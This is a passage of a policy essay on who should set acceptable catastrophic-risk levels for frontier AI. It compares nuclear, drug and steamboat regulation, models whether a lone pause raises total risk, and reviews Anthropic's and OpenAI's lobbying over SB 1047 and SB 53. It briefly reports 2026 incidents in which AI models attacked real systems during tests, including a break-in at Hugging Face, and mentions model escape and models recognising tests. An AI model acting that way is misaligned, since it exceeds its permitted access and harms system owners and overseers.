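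The HSE set its figure for sites where the dangers are mostly local and workers and neighbours often benefit, so it doesn't apply neatly to AI. But it shows that a public body can publish and defend a number for the tolerable risk of mass death, which no frontier developer has done.

### Disasters and deadlines

Behrens and Özcan compare nuclear power, food, medicines and aviation in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, a review for the International Center for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank. They find that comprehensive rules on risk often arrived surprisingly late, after an accident had drawn attention to the danger. The United States, for example, passed a safety law for federally owned dams in 1978, after several major failures, including the collapse of the Teton Dam in 1976.

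Drug regulation followed the same pattern. In 1937 an American company sold a liquid medicine containing a poisonous solvent, and more than 100 people died. In 1938 Congress required manufacturers to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that new drugs were safe, but a company could start selling a drug if the FDA did not object within a fixed period, normally 60 days. When a company applied to sell the sedative thalidomide in 1960, the FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey kept it off the market by repeatedly finding the application incomplete, which restarted the waiting period. Thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of children in other countries, and in 1962 Congress required companies to get the FDA's explicit approval before selling a new drug.

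The 1938 law had the same weakness as OpenAI's June blueprint, which would let a developer release a model if CAISI missed its deadline. Kelsey could lawfully postpone her deadline, but CAISI apparently could not if it simply lacked staff.

The history of steamboats shows that expert knowledge of a hazard doesn't by itself create a public authority to regulate it. Boiler explosions killed many passengers on American rivers in the early 19th century. In the 1830s the Franklin Institute, a scientific society in Philadelphia, investigated the causes with federal money and recommended rules. Congress passed a law in 1838, but it gave inspectors no real technical standards. In 1852, after many more deaths, Congress set a maximum working pressure of 110 pounds per square inch, required regular pressure tests and created a proper inspection service. Owners had resisted interference with private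 property, and legislators had doubted that they should regulate it. Ignorance does not account for most of the delay, because experts had explained much of the problem 16 years earlier.

### Can a standard come before the science?

Behrens and Özcan's main finding is that, in the four industries they studied, government agencies commonly define the acceptable risk and companies must prove that their products or plants meet it. In AI, they found mostly self-governance and voluntary promises. They wrote before the EU could enforce its rules on frontier models, but developers everywhere still write their own risk tolerances.

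Their comparison has some weaknesses. They deliberately chose industries with well-developed systems for managing risk, so they were likely to find strong regulators. They also say the NRC requires operators to keep the yearly risk of core damage below 1 in 10,000 per reactor, but the NRC has mainly used that figure as guidance rather than as a binding limit. And they describe how these industries work today, which doesn't tell us who should have set the limits when the technologies were new.

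To fill this gap, critics of self-regulation in AI argue that aviation, medicines and nuclear power all lacked mature safety science at first, and that pressure from government standards produced it. The weakened bacteria support this claim well. Medicines support it partly, because scientists had developed randomised trials before the 1962 law, but the law made companies run well-controlled studies on a scale they had rarely attempted. The AEC's 135 days of hearings on emergency cooling also forced a detailed examination of evidence that the industry had previously taken on trust, and led to stricter criteria.

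Defenders of the current arrangement can reply that these standards relied on advantages AI lacks. The FAA based its one-in-a-billion figure on decades of flying. Reactor analysts could test a pump thousands of times, and pumps changed little from year to year. A frontier model may gain abilities that nobody predicted, and its failures can depend on what it was asked or whether it recognised a test. Human attackers also adapt to safeguards. The NRC left sabotage out of its 1983 safety goals because it had no basis for measuring that risk. Deliberate misuse is one of the main ways AI could cause a catastrophe, so even the most developed precedent offers little help with that risk.

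This reply is persuasive only about numerical limits on the probability of catastrophe. Credible limits of this kind came late in every industry that adopted them, and a government that demanded such a number from AI developers tomorrow would probably receive guesses. But governments used other standards to limit risk long before they could calculate that probability. They required containment buildings, pressure tests, clinical trials and backup systems, and they refused permission when a company's evidence was too weak. A public body could impose similar conditions on AI now, such as a minimum performance for safeguards against expert attack or a secure test environment for models that can hack.

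The defenders' point about data is also awkward for developers, since aviation's accident records are so useful partly because governments required companies to report crashes and let officials investigate them. A public body with similar powers could begin to build such records for AI.

Speed is a more serious difference. The NRC adopted its goals 32 years after Congress authorised regulation, and the HSE took 14 years to publish its limits. An AI regulator that learned at that rate would be studying models that nobody had used for a decade. The AEC's backlog in the 1960s suggests that a regulator with full legal power can still fall behind when its industry grows much faster than it does. Companies might answer that they can revise a safety framework in weeks, but they could also loosen it in that time.

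Most of these regulators also learned from disasters that killed a limited number of people. Nobody can responsibly wait for the first AI catastrophe to learn what level of catastrophic risk is acceptable. Three Mile Island is a more hopeful precedent, because the accident changed American regulation without a large release of radiation. The 2026 incidents in which AI models attacked real systems during tests could do the same for AI regulation, if a public body can investigate them fully and require changes.

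## If no public body can set the level, should firms slow down?

One reply to the interim argument is that an industry without a competent regulator can wait for one instead of setting risk levels itself. If nobody is entitled to accept a serious risk on the public's behalf, the default is not to impose it. On this view, a developer should leave its next model untrained or unreleased until a public body can approve it, just as the town in the earlier example could keep its new bridge closed until it found an inspector.

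One premise of the argument is that development continues until a competent public body exists, and the reply is that it need not. A developer that waits is also making a decision about risk, but it keeps the risk at the level people already live with, so it does not need anyone's permission.

The default can't cover every risk. Drivers put pedestrians in some danger without asking them, and few people think driving is wrong for that reason. The default is most convincing for a risk that is large and irreversible, that people can't avoid, and that mainly benefits the company creating it. Someone would still have to decide which models are safe enough to be exempt, so the reply doesn't remove the need for a risk tolerance. But it does shift the burden of proof to the developer, who would have to show that a model's added risk was negligible before going ahead, and would wait if the evidence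 was unclear.

### Halting, slowing and holding back release

People who want companies to slow down have quite different things in mind:

| Policy | What the company stops | What it continues | Dangers that remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A halt | Training more capable models, and research towards them | Existing products and safety research | Misuse and failures of existing models |
| A slower pace | Some training runs or uses of new models, for a limited time | Most development | The same dangers, but later and perhaps with better safeguards |
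| Holding back release | Selling a new model | Training the model and using it internally | Theft, escape and dangerous uses inside the company |

In November 2026, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Such a pause protects the public from misuse by customers, but not from what a model does before release. For example, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems during an internal test, so a ban on selling them would not have prevented the attack.

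In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues for slowing down without halting training. Companies would take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. He thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones. Researchers can learn a great deal from current models, and he believes an extra year or two of study could greatly reduce the risk.

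Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, compares slowing AI development to driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon and slowing from 90 to 50 km/h when the only safe course is to stop. After reading Amodei's more detailed proposals in November, he revised the lower speed to 85 km/h in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026). The comparison is apt if the extra time doesn't help researchers find out where the danger lies. If it does help, a slower pace has some value, and the dispute is about whether they would learn fast enough.

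Most of the prominent proposals are for a joint halt. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose an agreement led by the United States and China that would restrict large training runs and dangerous research while preserving access to current AI applications. In July, the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit forecasting group, proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). One of its forecasters, Eli Lifland, wants a pause in AI research as soon as possible, to buy time and show China that the United States is serious about a deal. If negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, Lifland would resume development as slowly as possible without losing to China (*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, 2026).

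### The answer from competition

Anthropic's answer mainly concerns a company that pauses alone. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) introduced the argument that if one developer paused to improve its safeguards while others continued without strong ones, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The developer that paused would also lose its ability to do safety research, and its pause could leave the world less safe. Anthropic acknowledges that this has not happened yet but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

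A model with two firms shows when a pause would raise total risk. Suppose firm A is careful, and its work adds a risk *R* of 1 in 20,000 per year, like the guarded model in the earlier biological weapon example. If A pauses, a share *d* of its activity moves to firm B, which is less careful, so the same activity is *k* times as risky there. The risk from A's original activity changes from *R* to *d* × *k* × *R*, so the pause raises total risk only if *d* × *k* is greater than 1.

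| Share of A's activity that moves to B (*d*) | B's risk as a multiple of A's (*k*) | Yearly risk after the pause (5 in 100,000 before) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 5 in 100,000 |
| 90% | 1.25 | 5.6 in 100,000 |
| 30% | 2 | 3 in 100,000 |
| 30% | 10 | 15 in 100,000 |
| 5% | 10 | 2.5 in 100,000 |

If firm B is as careful as firm A, a pause by A can't raise total risk, even if all of A's activity moves to B. But if B is ten times as risky, the pause raises total risk when more than a tenth of that activity moves. Anthropic's argument is therefore coherent, but it depends on how much activity would move and how much riskier the other firm is, neither of which Anthropic estimates in its policy.

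The relevant activity also differs from one danger to another. For biological weapons, it is use by would-be attackers, a tiny and unusual group. If B already offers an equally capable model without safeguards, attackers who know about it are probably using it, so A's pause sends few new ones to B. In this case *k* is large but *d* is small.

The risk of loss of control depends on how much the firms train powerful models and use them internally. B can't immediately take over A's training runs, because it would need more chips and staff. But over a year or two, revenue from A's former customers could pay for both. A short pause by A should therefore shift less of this activity to B than a long one would.

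The model also assumes that A's work has no effect on how B behaves. Amodei concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field", since competitors try to catch up. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence to lead on safety, and so encourages others to race too. If A's pause made B less hurried, B's existing work might become safer, and the total could fall even with *d* × *k* above 1. A's pause could also make B's work less safe if B relied on safety methods that A invented. But A could pause training new models and continue its safety research on existing ones, which Amodei describes as "an almost endless gold mine" of insight.

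### A race to be first

A stronger version of the competition argument concerns who builds the most powerful systems first. In a comment on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Roger Dearnaley imagines a company that expects an 80% chance of success if it develops AI quickly itself, but only 60% if anyone else does. On those estimates, stopping alone appears to lower the chance of success.

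To extend his example, suppose two companies are equally likely to finish first. If both race, the chance of disaster is 30%, halfway between 20% and 40%. If the careful one drops out and nothing else changes, it rises to 40%. But dropping out might also persuade governments to impose a joint slowdown. If the slowdown cut the chance to 5%, dropping out would be better than racing as long as the slowdown was more than about 29% likely.

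A company's withdrawal could plausibly have some effect of this kind. Williams and Freund, of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a London nonprofit, think a pause by Anthropic would have been a credible signal of serious risk and could have prompted action on the collective problem. But they doubt that Anthropic would ever have paused under its old policy.

Even if racing is the better bet in this example, the public still faces a 30% chance of disaster. Spread evenly over ten years, that is about 3.5% a year, some 350 times the tolerance in the earlier worked example. Competition may mean that one company's withdrawal would make things worse, but it doesn't make the remaining risk acceptable.

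### Evidence on displacement

No one seems to have directly measured how much activity moves to competitors when one company pauses alone. StanislavKrym quotes Amodei as writing that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, which suggests that many customers could switch to a similar model if one company fell behind.

Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic's shares jumped on the news of its delay in November. This is weak evidence that a short pause loses a firm little business, because Anthropic kept selling its existing models and other news may have moved the price. Investors might react very differently to a year-long pause.

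Rivals can also follow a pause instead of exploiting it. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks in August 2026, and Anthropic then disclosed a several-week pause in training unreleased models. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) describes the two companies as apparently competing to look more attentive to safety while trying not to slow down so much that they lost customers. But each was responding to its own incidents, so the episode doesn't show that OpenAI's pause caused Anthropic's.

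As for *k*, the leading American developers don't seem to differ tenfold in risk. Stelling and colleagues scored the 2025 safety frameworks of Anthropic and OpenAI almost equally, and Anthropic's Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model in the tests that followed the July incident. Documents and a single incident are poor measures of risk, and some other developers may be much less careful. But if those developers are also well behind the frontier, they could take over less of the most dangerous work.

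Every company also has a motive to see itself as firm A. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a GovAI brief by Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), warns that bias may lead companies to overrate their own safety measures and underrate those of competitors. If two equally careful firms each believe the other is twice as dangerous, each will refuse to pause alone for fear of raising the total risk, although neither pause would raise it.

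### Promises that depend on competitors

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) makes some of its promises conditional on what competitors do. The main ones apply to "highly capable" models, which could replace its entire research staff at a competitive cost or dramatically speed up AI progress. Anthropic promises to delay development and deployment as needed in two situations:

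- If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument of this kind, it will match or exceed their overall reduction of risk.

Neither promise applies if a close competitor has weak safeguards, which is when the public most needs protection. Anthropic clarified in April that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too, but it did not commit to pausing.

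Anthropic could also easily escape the second promise without acting in bad faith, because the promise requires evidence about every relevant competitor. If there are five competitors, and each independently has an 80% chance of demonstrating strong safety measures, the chance that all five do so is about 33%. A single company that kept its safety measures secret could release Anthropic from the promise, even if those measures were excellent.

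Under a conditional promise shared by all developers, each would be careful if it could see that the others were. But if they lacked evidence about one another, they could all keep the promise while carrying on with weaker safeguards. The promise therefore achieves little unless companies can verify each other's practices. Anthropic partly recognises this, and hopes that developers will invest in "legible demonstrations" that they prioritise safety.

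Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic's old policy began with strong requirements, which the company could relax if competitors did less. The new policy begins with weaker commitments and adds stronger ones if competitors do more or if Anthropic has a clear lead. They still judged the change more favourably after studying it, because they prefer honesty about constraints to a promise that the company wouldn't keep. The old policy had also given Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had reached a threshold, since admitting it could trigger a costly pause.

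### Judging risk relative to rivals

Williams and colleagues found that at least six developers considered competitors' models in their 2025 safety frameworks. The researchers don't object to measuring the risk a model adds to a baseline, but they worry about using a less careful competitor as that baseline. They find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to let it lower its safety standards because a rival had killed more passengers.

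Before relaxing a safeguard on these grounds, a company would have to show that the rival's model was equally dangerous, that the rival's safeguards were weaker, and that total risk would not rise meaningfully. Each is hard to show. In 2025 Anthropic could not say definitively whether its own Claude Opus 4 had passed a capability threshold, and a company knows far less about a rival's model than about its own. Some of the rival's safeguards may also be secret.

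For misuse, total risk would stay the same only if attackers knew about the unguarded model, could easily switch to it, and gained nothing from using both models together. Williams and colleagues consider the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely. For loss of control, they give the example of a model with a 1% chance of causing such an event. Adding a second model like it could double the probability, and the two might also make each other more dangerous.

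Small increases in risk can accumulate as well. If ten successive decisions each raise total risk by 10%, an increase that might look minor each time, the total ends up about 2.6 times as high. Risk can also rise abruptly when one company abandons its safeguards and several others follow.

Developers have set some limits on this reasoning. OpenAI's 2025 framework allowed it to relax safeguards only if it publicly acknowledged the change, judged that overall risk would not rise meaningfully, and remained more protective than the other developer. If industry-wide risk is high and Anthropic justifies proceeding partly by comparing itself with competitors, it must now publish that comparison and describe its efforts to encourage regulation. If the comparison plays a major role, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees help choose the board, must both approve the Risk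 Report. These rules would make a lower standard more visible, but companies would still apply them to themselves.

### The employees' letter

In June 2026 Anthropic argued that the world would benefit from being able to slow or temporarily halt AI development, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). It thought the leading developers would have to take part and show credibly that they had slowed down. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*, Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, doubted that the call was genuine and said he thought Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted to keep going at full speed.

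The following month, more than 1,100 employees of frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a number that later rose to 1,386. They warned that automated AI research might outpace people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems, and that each company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown or promise that their employers would slow down.

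Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, both signed the letter, and their companies endorsed it within hours. OpenAI's statement, which Mowshowitz quotes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, said pacing would be needed "at some point in the future". The AI Daily Brief, a newsletter, saw merit in the criticism that the industry was asking Washington to stop work the industry could in theory stop itself. But many signatories had no power to stop their company's work, and those who did still faced the competition the letter describes.

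### What companies did in 2026

| When | Action | Stated or reported reason |
|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI paused some training for two weeks | The attack on Hugging Face |
| Announced around 1 September | Anthropic paused the training of unreleased models for several weeks | Two incidents reported in late July |
| September | OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, due for release in October | Poor results in alignment tests |
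| November | Anthropic delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks | Better security and alignment |
| November | Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait before using a new frontier model to improve later ones | A first step towards a speed limit |

OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said GPT-6.1 Astra fell short of the company's standards, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, between two and a half and seven weeks after the planned date. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra protected the public from a flawed model without slowing frontier development much, so a company can evidently refuse to release a model that fails its tests and still ship a successor soon afterwards.

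Anthropic's November delay was unusual because no incident prompted it (Ortutay 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). The company delayed only pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data, and continued its other research. Amodei calls six weeks a very substantial delay in such a close race. Lifland, however, reports that the AI Futures Project's model estimates that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or about 5–7% of its length. He thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

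The 14-day wait could matter more if Anthropic kept it up. Lifland estimates that this would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model to estimate that a 14-day wait would postpone superintelligence by 37 days. The delay from a 60-day wait is limited because researchers could keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. If the delay grew in proportion to the wait, postponing superintelligence by a year would require a wait of nearly six months. These figures all come from one uncertain model, so the two analyses do not independently confirm each other.

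A delay can also do more than postpone dangerous capabilities. Anthropic wanted the six weeks to improve the security around its model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it. If that work prevented a theft, the delay would have been worthwhile even if dangerous capabilities arrived no later than they otherwise would have. But outsiders can't easily tell how a company uses the time. Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had simply reached a natural break between training runs. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a nonprofit on AI standards, told Nolan that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing", not just ad hoc decisions to slow down.

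### The costs of waiting

Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is right, a long delay would lead to many deaths that AI could have prevented. Those patients haven't agreed to wait, so developers can say that a halt also leaves people worse off without their consent. But a developer that waits fails to help patients, while one that releases a dangerous model creates a new threat, and people disagree about how much this difference matters.

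Whether firms should slow down depends heavily on the size of the possible catastrophe. Suppose advanced AI would eventually prevent 10 million deaths a year, so that a year's delay leads to 10 million more deaths. If the catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people, the delay saves more lives on average than it loses as long as it lowers the probability of catastrophe by more than 1 in 800. If the worst possible catastrophe would kill a million people, a year's delay would lose more lives than it saved even if it were certain to prevent that catastrophe. The calculation treats all deaths alike and ignores future generations, whose interests would strengthen the case for waiting if humanity might die out.

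The lost benefits are a weaker objection to short delays. If a six-week pause in pretraining delays dangerous capabilities by two or three days, it presumably delays the benefits of those capabilities by about the same amount. Companies could also keep using existing models in medical research during a halt on more powerful ones.

Amodei's other main objection to a pause is that it could let authoritarian states build powerful AI first. He puts the American lead over Chinese models at rarely more than 6 to 12 months. A six-week delay would shorten a lead of that length by at most 12–23%. The risk of losing the lead is therefore a reason to limit how long American companies slow down together, but not to refuse any slowdown. Amodei argues that the United States has room for reasonable precautions and has other ways to hold China back.

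Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the lead. If so, American companies could not safely wait long enough by themselves, and an agreement with China becomes much more important. Better security also helps protect the lead, because a rival state that can steal a model's weights doesn't need to train its own.

### A defence of companies or a case for binding rules?

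The argument from competition gives a developer a reasonable excuse for not stopping alone, at least if its rivals are much more dangerous and would take over enough of its work. It gives far less support to the claim that developers should set the level of risk. If the developers with the weakest protections determine how fast the others move, a careful company controls only the risk its own models add, and the total danger to the public depends heavily on companies whose judgement it distrusts.

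A binding rule addresses this because it restrains rivals too. In the two-firm model with *d* at 30% and *k* at 10, a lone pause raises the risk from 5 to 15 in 100,000 per year. If a law stopped four-fifths of the work that would have moved to the riskier firm, the share that moves would fall to 6% and the risk to 3 in 100,000. A rule can therefore make a pause worthwhile without covering every company in the world, but how much it must cover depends on how dangerous the remaining companies are.

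AI companies can't always arrange a slowdown among themselves the way scientists arranged their 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA experiments. Amodei notes that some useful forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult and need government support.

Williams and Freund conclude that, if collective action is the core problem, Anthropic should by its own logic push for stronger regulation. Writing in early 2026, they thought it was doing less than that logic required. Holden Karnofsky, who led the development of the new policy, had said that sufficient regulation didn't look likely. His forecast may have been fair, but a company with Anthropic's influence can affect whether it comes true. Amodei later proposed giving government the power to block models, which is closer to what the argument requires.

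Lifland supports such a power even though he expects officials to make contested judgements based on immature science. He thinks this is better than trusting companies to weigh the risks and benefits of their own activities in the public interest.

A company can sincerely want a rule for everyone while believing that acting alone would be useless. Factory owners have supported pollution limits for the same reason. Some critics are therefore too quick to conclude that executives who ask for limits should simply impose them on themselves. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, mocks Altman for worrying about the pace of AI as if nobody in his position could do anything about it. But the futility of acting alone excuses a company only from steps that competitors could exploit. It doesn't explain why a developer would withhold its estimates of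 how dangerous its rivals are and how much work a pause would displace, or decline to commit in advance to stop if the others did.

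## Does the argument serve firms by delaying oversight?

Critics often attribute this kind of reluctance to self-interest, because a company that sets its own risk tolerance benefits for as long as nobody else can set it. Their bad-faith charge is that developers say they want a competent public body but would rather not have one. Their delay charge is that the interim argument gives legislators a reason to put off creating such a body, whether or not the developers are sincere.

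Developers can delay oversight without being dishonest. Suppose a legislature considers one bill a year to create a competent public body, and each bill has a one-in-three chance of passing. The chance that none passes in three years is about 30%. If developers raise honest objections that halve each bill's chance of passing, the chance that none passes rises to about 58%.

The bad-faith charge is harder to test, because sincere and insincere developers often behave alike. They should differ most in these situations:

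| Situation | A sincere developer | A developer in bad faith |
|---|---|---|
| A bill would create the missing body | Supports it, or proposes changes that leave the body able to do its job | Praises the aim, then opposes the bill or strips out the body's powers |
| A public body becomes more expert | Supports giving it more authority | Finds a new objection |
| A binding rule is likely to pass and would cost the company money | Still supports it | Supports only rules that are cheap or unlikely to pass |

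Opposition to a single bill is weak evidence that a company is insincere, and a pattern over several years is more informative. If a sincere company would oppose a typical state bill 50% of the time and an insincere one 90% of the time, someone who began with 50% confidence that a company is insincere should rise to only about 64% after seeing it oppose one bill.

### SB 1047 and the Frontier Model Division

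The first serious test came in California in 2024. Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 would have required developers to adopt safety plans and assess the risk of catastrophe for models that cost more than $100 million to train. An early version, analysed by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, would have created a Frontier Model Division in the state's technology department to review developers' annual certifications. By the summer the legislature had moved the proposed division to the Government Operations Agency, and the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described its job as overseeing the whole process of planning, risk assessment and outside audit. The division would have been a small version of the public body that, according to the interim argument, does not yet exist.

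In a letter of 23 July, Anthropic (2024) offered to support the bill if the legislature made a long list of changes, including removing the division. Anthropic objected that the state agencies had a broad and vague mandate in a field without established best practices, and that they lacked "firsthand experience developing frontier models". It wanted each company to publish a safety plan but decide its contents. Under this proposal, the state could act before any harm occurred only if a company failed to publish or follow its plan, made false statements about it, or created an imminent catastrophic risk. If a poor plan contributed to a catastrophe, the company would share the liability.

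This is an early form of the interim argument, and it is circular in the way described earlier. The division lacked experience because it didn't exist yet, and Anthropic's amendment would have kept it from gaining any. But in the same letter, Anthropic wrote that it did not believe the private sector had adequate incentives to manage catastrophic risks, which a company acting in bad faith would have had little reason to admit. It also asked for more legal liability for companies like itself.

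Wiener accepted many of the changes on 15 August. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at one of the bill's sponsors, explains them in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. The amendments removed the division and gave its three most important tasks to the Government Operations Agency: updating the computing threshold, issuing safety guidance and regulating auditors. They kept a Board of Frontier Models to oversee that work and expanded it from five members to nine to add expertise in weapons, cybersecurity and AI safety. The table compares these versions with SB 53, the law that California passed a year later.

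| | SB 1047 before the August amendments | SB 1047 as amended | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist public body | Frontier Model Division | Board of Frontier Models | None |
| Standard of safety | "Reasonable assurance" against catastrophe | "Reasonable care" | The developer's own published framework |
| Fines before harm | For any violation | Only for imminent risk | For breaking the framework or the disclosure rules |
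| Outside audits | Required, with optional state guidance for auditors | Required, under binding state rules | Not required |

The amendments weakened the state's enforcement powers, although the attorney general could still ask a court for an injunction before any harm occurred. But they also made the board larger and the audits stricter, so the claim that companies gutted the bill is too simple.

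On 21 August, Amodei sent Governor Gavin Newsom a second letter. Anthropic (2024) now thought the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but was not certain. It still worried about injunctions and how the state might supervise auditors. Amodei suggested that detailed rules could make more sense once best practices were better established, perhaps in as little as two to three years. He also doubted that Congress would act in time.

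On the same day, OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill outright. It argued that federal agencies should handle catastrophic risks as a matter of national security, and that states competing for specialists would dilute a limited supply. As evidence of federal progress, it cited President Biden's executive order on AI, companies' voluntary commitments to the White House and the new US AI Safety Institute. It had also endorsed a Senate bill to give the institute congressional backing. Wiener replied that OpenAI hadn't criticised any provision of his bill, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024).

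Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) reports that Google and Meta also opposed the bill, while Elon Musk joined Anthropic in cautious support. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce called the bill's requirements "premature" and said they would duplicate federal efforts. The Senate sent the bill to Newsom by 29 votes to 9, according to Senator Scott Wiener's office.

Newsom (2024) vetoed the bill on 29 September. He objected mainly that it covered only the largest models, which might give the public "a false sense of security" while smaller ones became just as dangerous. He also objected that it applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large model. He rejected the idea that California should wait for a catastrophe or leave regulation to the federal government, but he wanted rules based on "empirical evidence and science" and pointed to the guidance that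 the US AI Safety Institute was developing.

The veto is the best evidence for the charge that the argument delays oversight. An elected official who accepted that the danger was serious declined to create a public body, partly because the science was immature and a federal institute was working on it. But neither the institute nor the federal policies OpenAI relied on proved to be a stable substitute. President Trump revoked Biden's executive order in January 2025, five months after OpenAI had cited it. The Senate bill expired without becoming law. In June 2025 the administration renamed the institute CAISI and gave it a mission more focused on helping American industry. OpenAI could not have known any of this in August 2024, so these events show how an argument for waiting can cause delay, but not that OpenAI was insincere.

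The veto is weaker evidence that the companies caused the delay. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had made Newsom's main objection, that the bill ignored small models. He had also heard from members of Congress, investors and academics, and nobody knows whether he would have signed the bill if every developer had supported it.

### From SB 53 to the fight over state law

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom convened a group of experts whose advice shaped SB 53 (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025). The state Senate had passed an earlier version of SB 53 37–0. Endorsing the bill, Anthropic wrote that powerful AI "won't wait for consensus in Washington". It preferred SB 53's disclosure requirements to the "prescriptive technical mandates" in SB 1047. OpenAI, by contrast, wrote to Newsom in August 2025 asking California to treat a company as compliant if it had signed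 the EU's Code of Practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency such as CAISI.

Anthropic also backed New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. Both laws gave the public more information, and Illinois's added outside audits. But none of the three state laws Anthropic supported allows an official to reject a company's risk tolerance. Its support therefore rebuts the accusation that it opposes all regulation, but not the narrower one that it prefers laws that let companies set their own risk tolerance.

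The companies differed more sharply over preemption. In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House to relieve developers of state AI rules in return for voluntary cooperation with the federal government. That spring the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws. Amodei attacked it in *The New York Times* as too blunt and asked for a federal transparency standard instead. In July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. It would have made SB 53 largely unenforceable until 2035 without requiring Congress to create a replacement.

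The charge of delaying oversight fits a moratorium of that kind much better than it fits a federal law that replaces weaker state laws with stronger national ones. OpenAI's 2025 proposal was of the first kind, because the federal side of the exchange was voluntary. Its June 2026 blueprint is closer to the second, because it would preempt state laws after a federal framework is in place.

### Expertise without authority

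OpenAI has fairly consistently supported funding federal expertise. It backed the US AI Safety Institute in 2024 and asked Congress in 2026 to give CAISI money, permanent status and better pay. A company that wanted the government to stay ignorant would not do this. But a well-funded evaluator that can't block a release places little burden on a developer and may help it by finding flaws for free. Khan's commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) adds that OpenAI's plan assumes a new industry of private assessors. With only about five frontier developers to assess, a government-run service might be faster to set up.

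OpenAI's support for public authority over AI has fallen as the government has gained expertise, which is hard to reconcile with the interim argument. In May 2023 Altman asked the Senate to create an agency that would license the most capable AI projects and could revoke a licence if a company broke safety standards, as Wheeler (2023) recounts in *The three challenges of AI regulation*. The United States had no AI safety institute at the time. In May 2025, when it had had one for eighteen months, Altman told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous. The blueprint of June 2026 would give CAISI a duty to evaluate but no power to refuse. If lack of expertise were OpenAI's real reason for caution, its support for public authority should have grown as the government learned more.

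Altman may instead have changed his mind about the risk of losing to China, or concluded that a new administration would misuse a licensing power. But those are different reasons for leaving the decision with companies, and a more expert CAISI would not remove either.

Anthropic has acted more like a sincere developer. In August 2024 it predicted that stricter rules might make sense in two to three years, and in June 2026, slightly ahead of that schedule, its policy framework called for "regulatory authority with teeth". The main exception is its draft bill of October 2026, which would let the government block a model only for an imminent risk. Anthropic's July 2024 letter to California had proposed almost the same test for action before harm, so the draft offered government roughly the same power as before, although Anthropic now saw the danger as much greater. It promised to revise the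 draft only after the leak, which suggests that outside criticism affects what it asks for.

### Political money

Political spending can reveal preferences that public statements hide, though companies and their backers don't always want the same things. Leading the Future, a group of political committees, launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, an investor in OpenAI, and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. The group wants a uniform national policy and opposes what it sees as a patchwork of restrictive state laws. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, a candidate for Congress who had sponsored the RAISE Act in New York's legislature. Meta separately put tens of millions of dollars into committees that support state candidates friendly to the AI industry.

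Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. The opposing group, Leading the Future, started with at least five times that amount.

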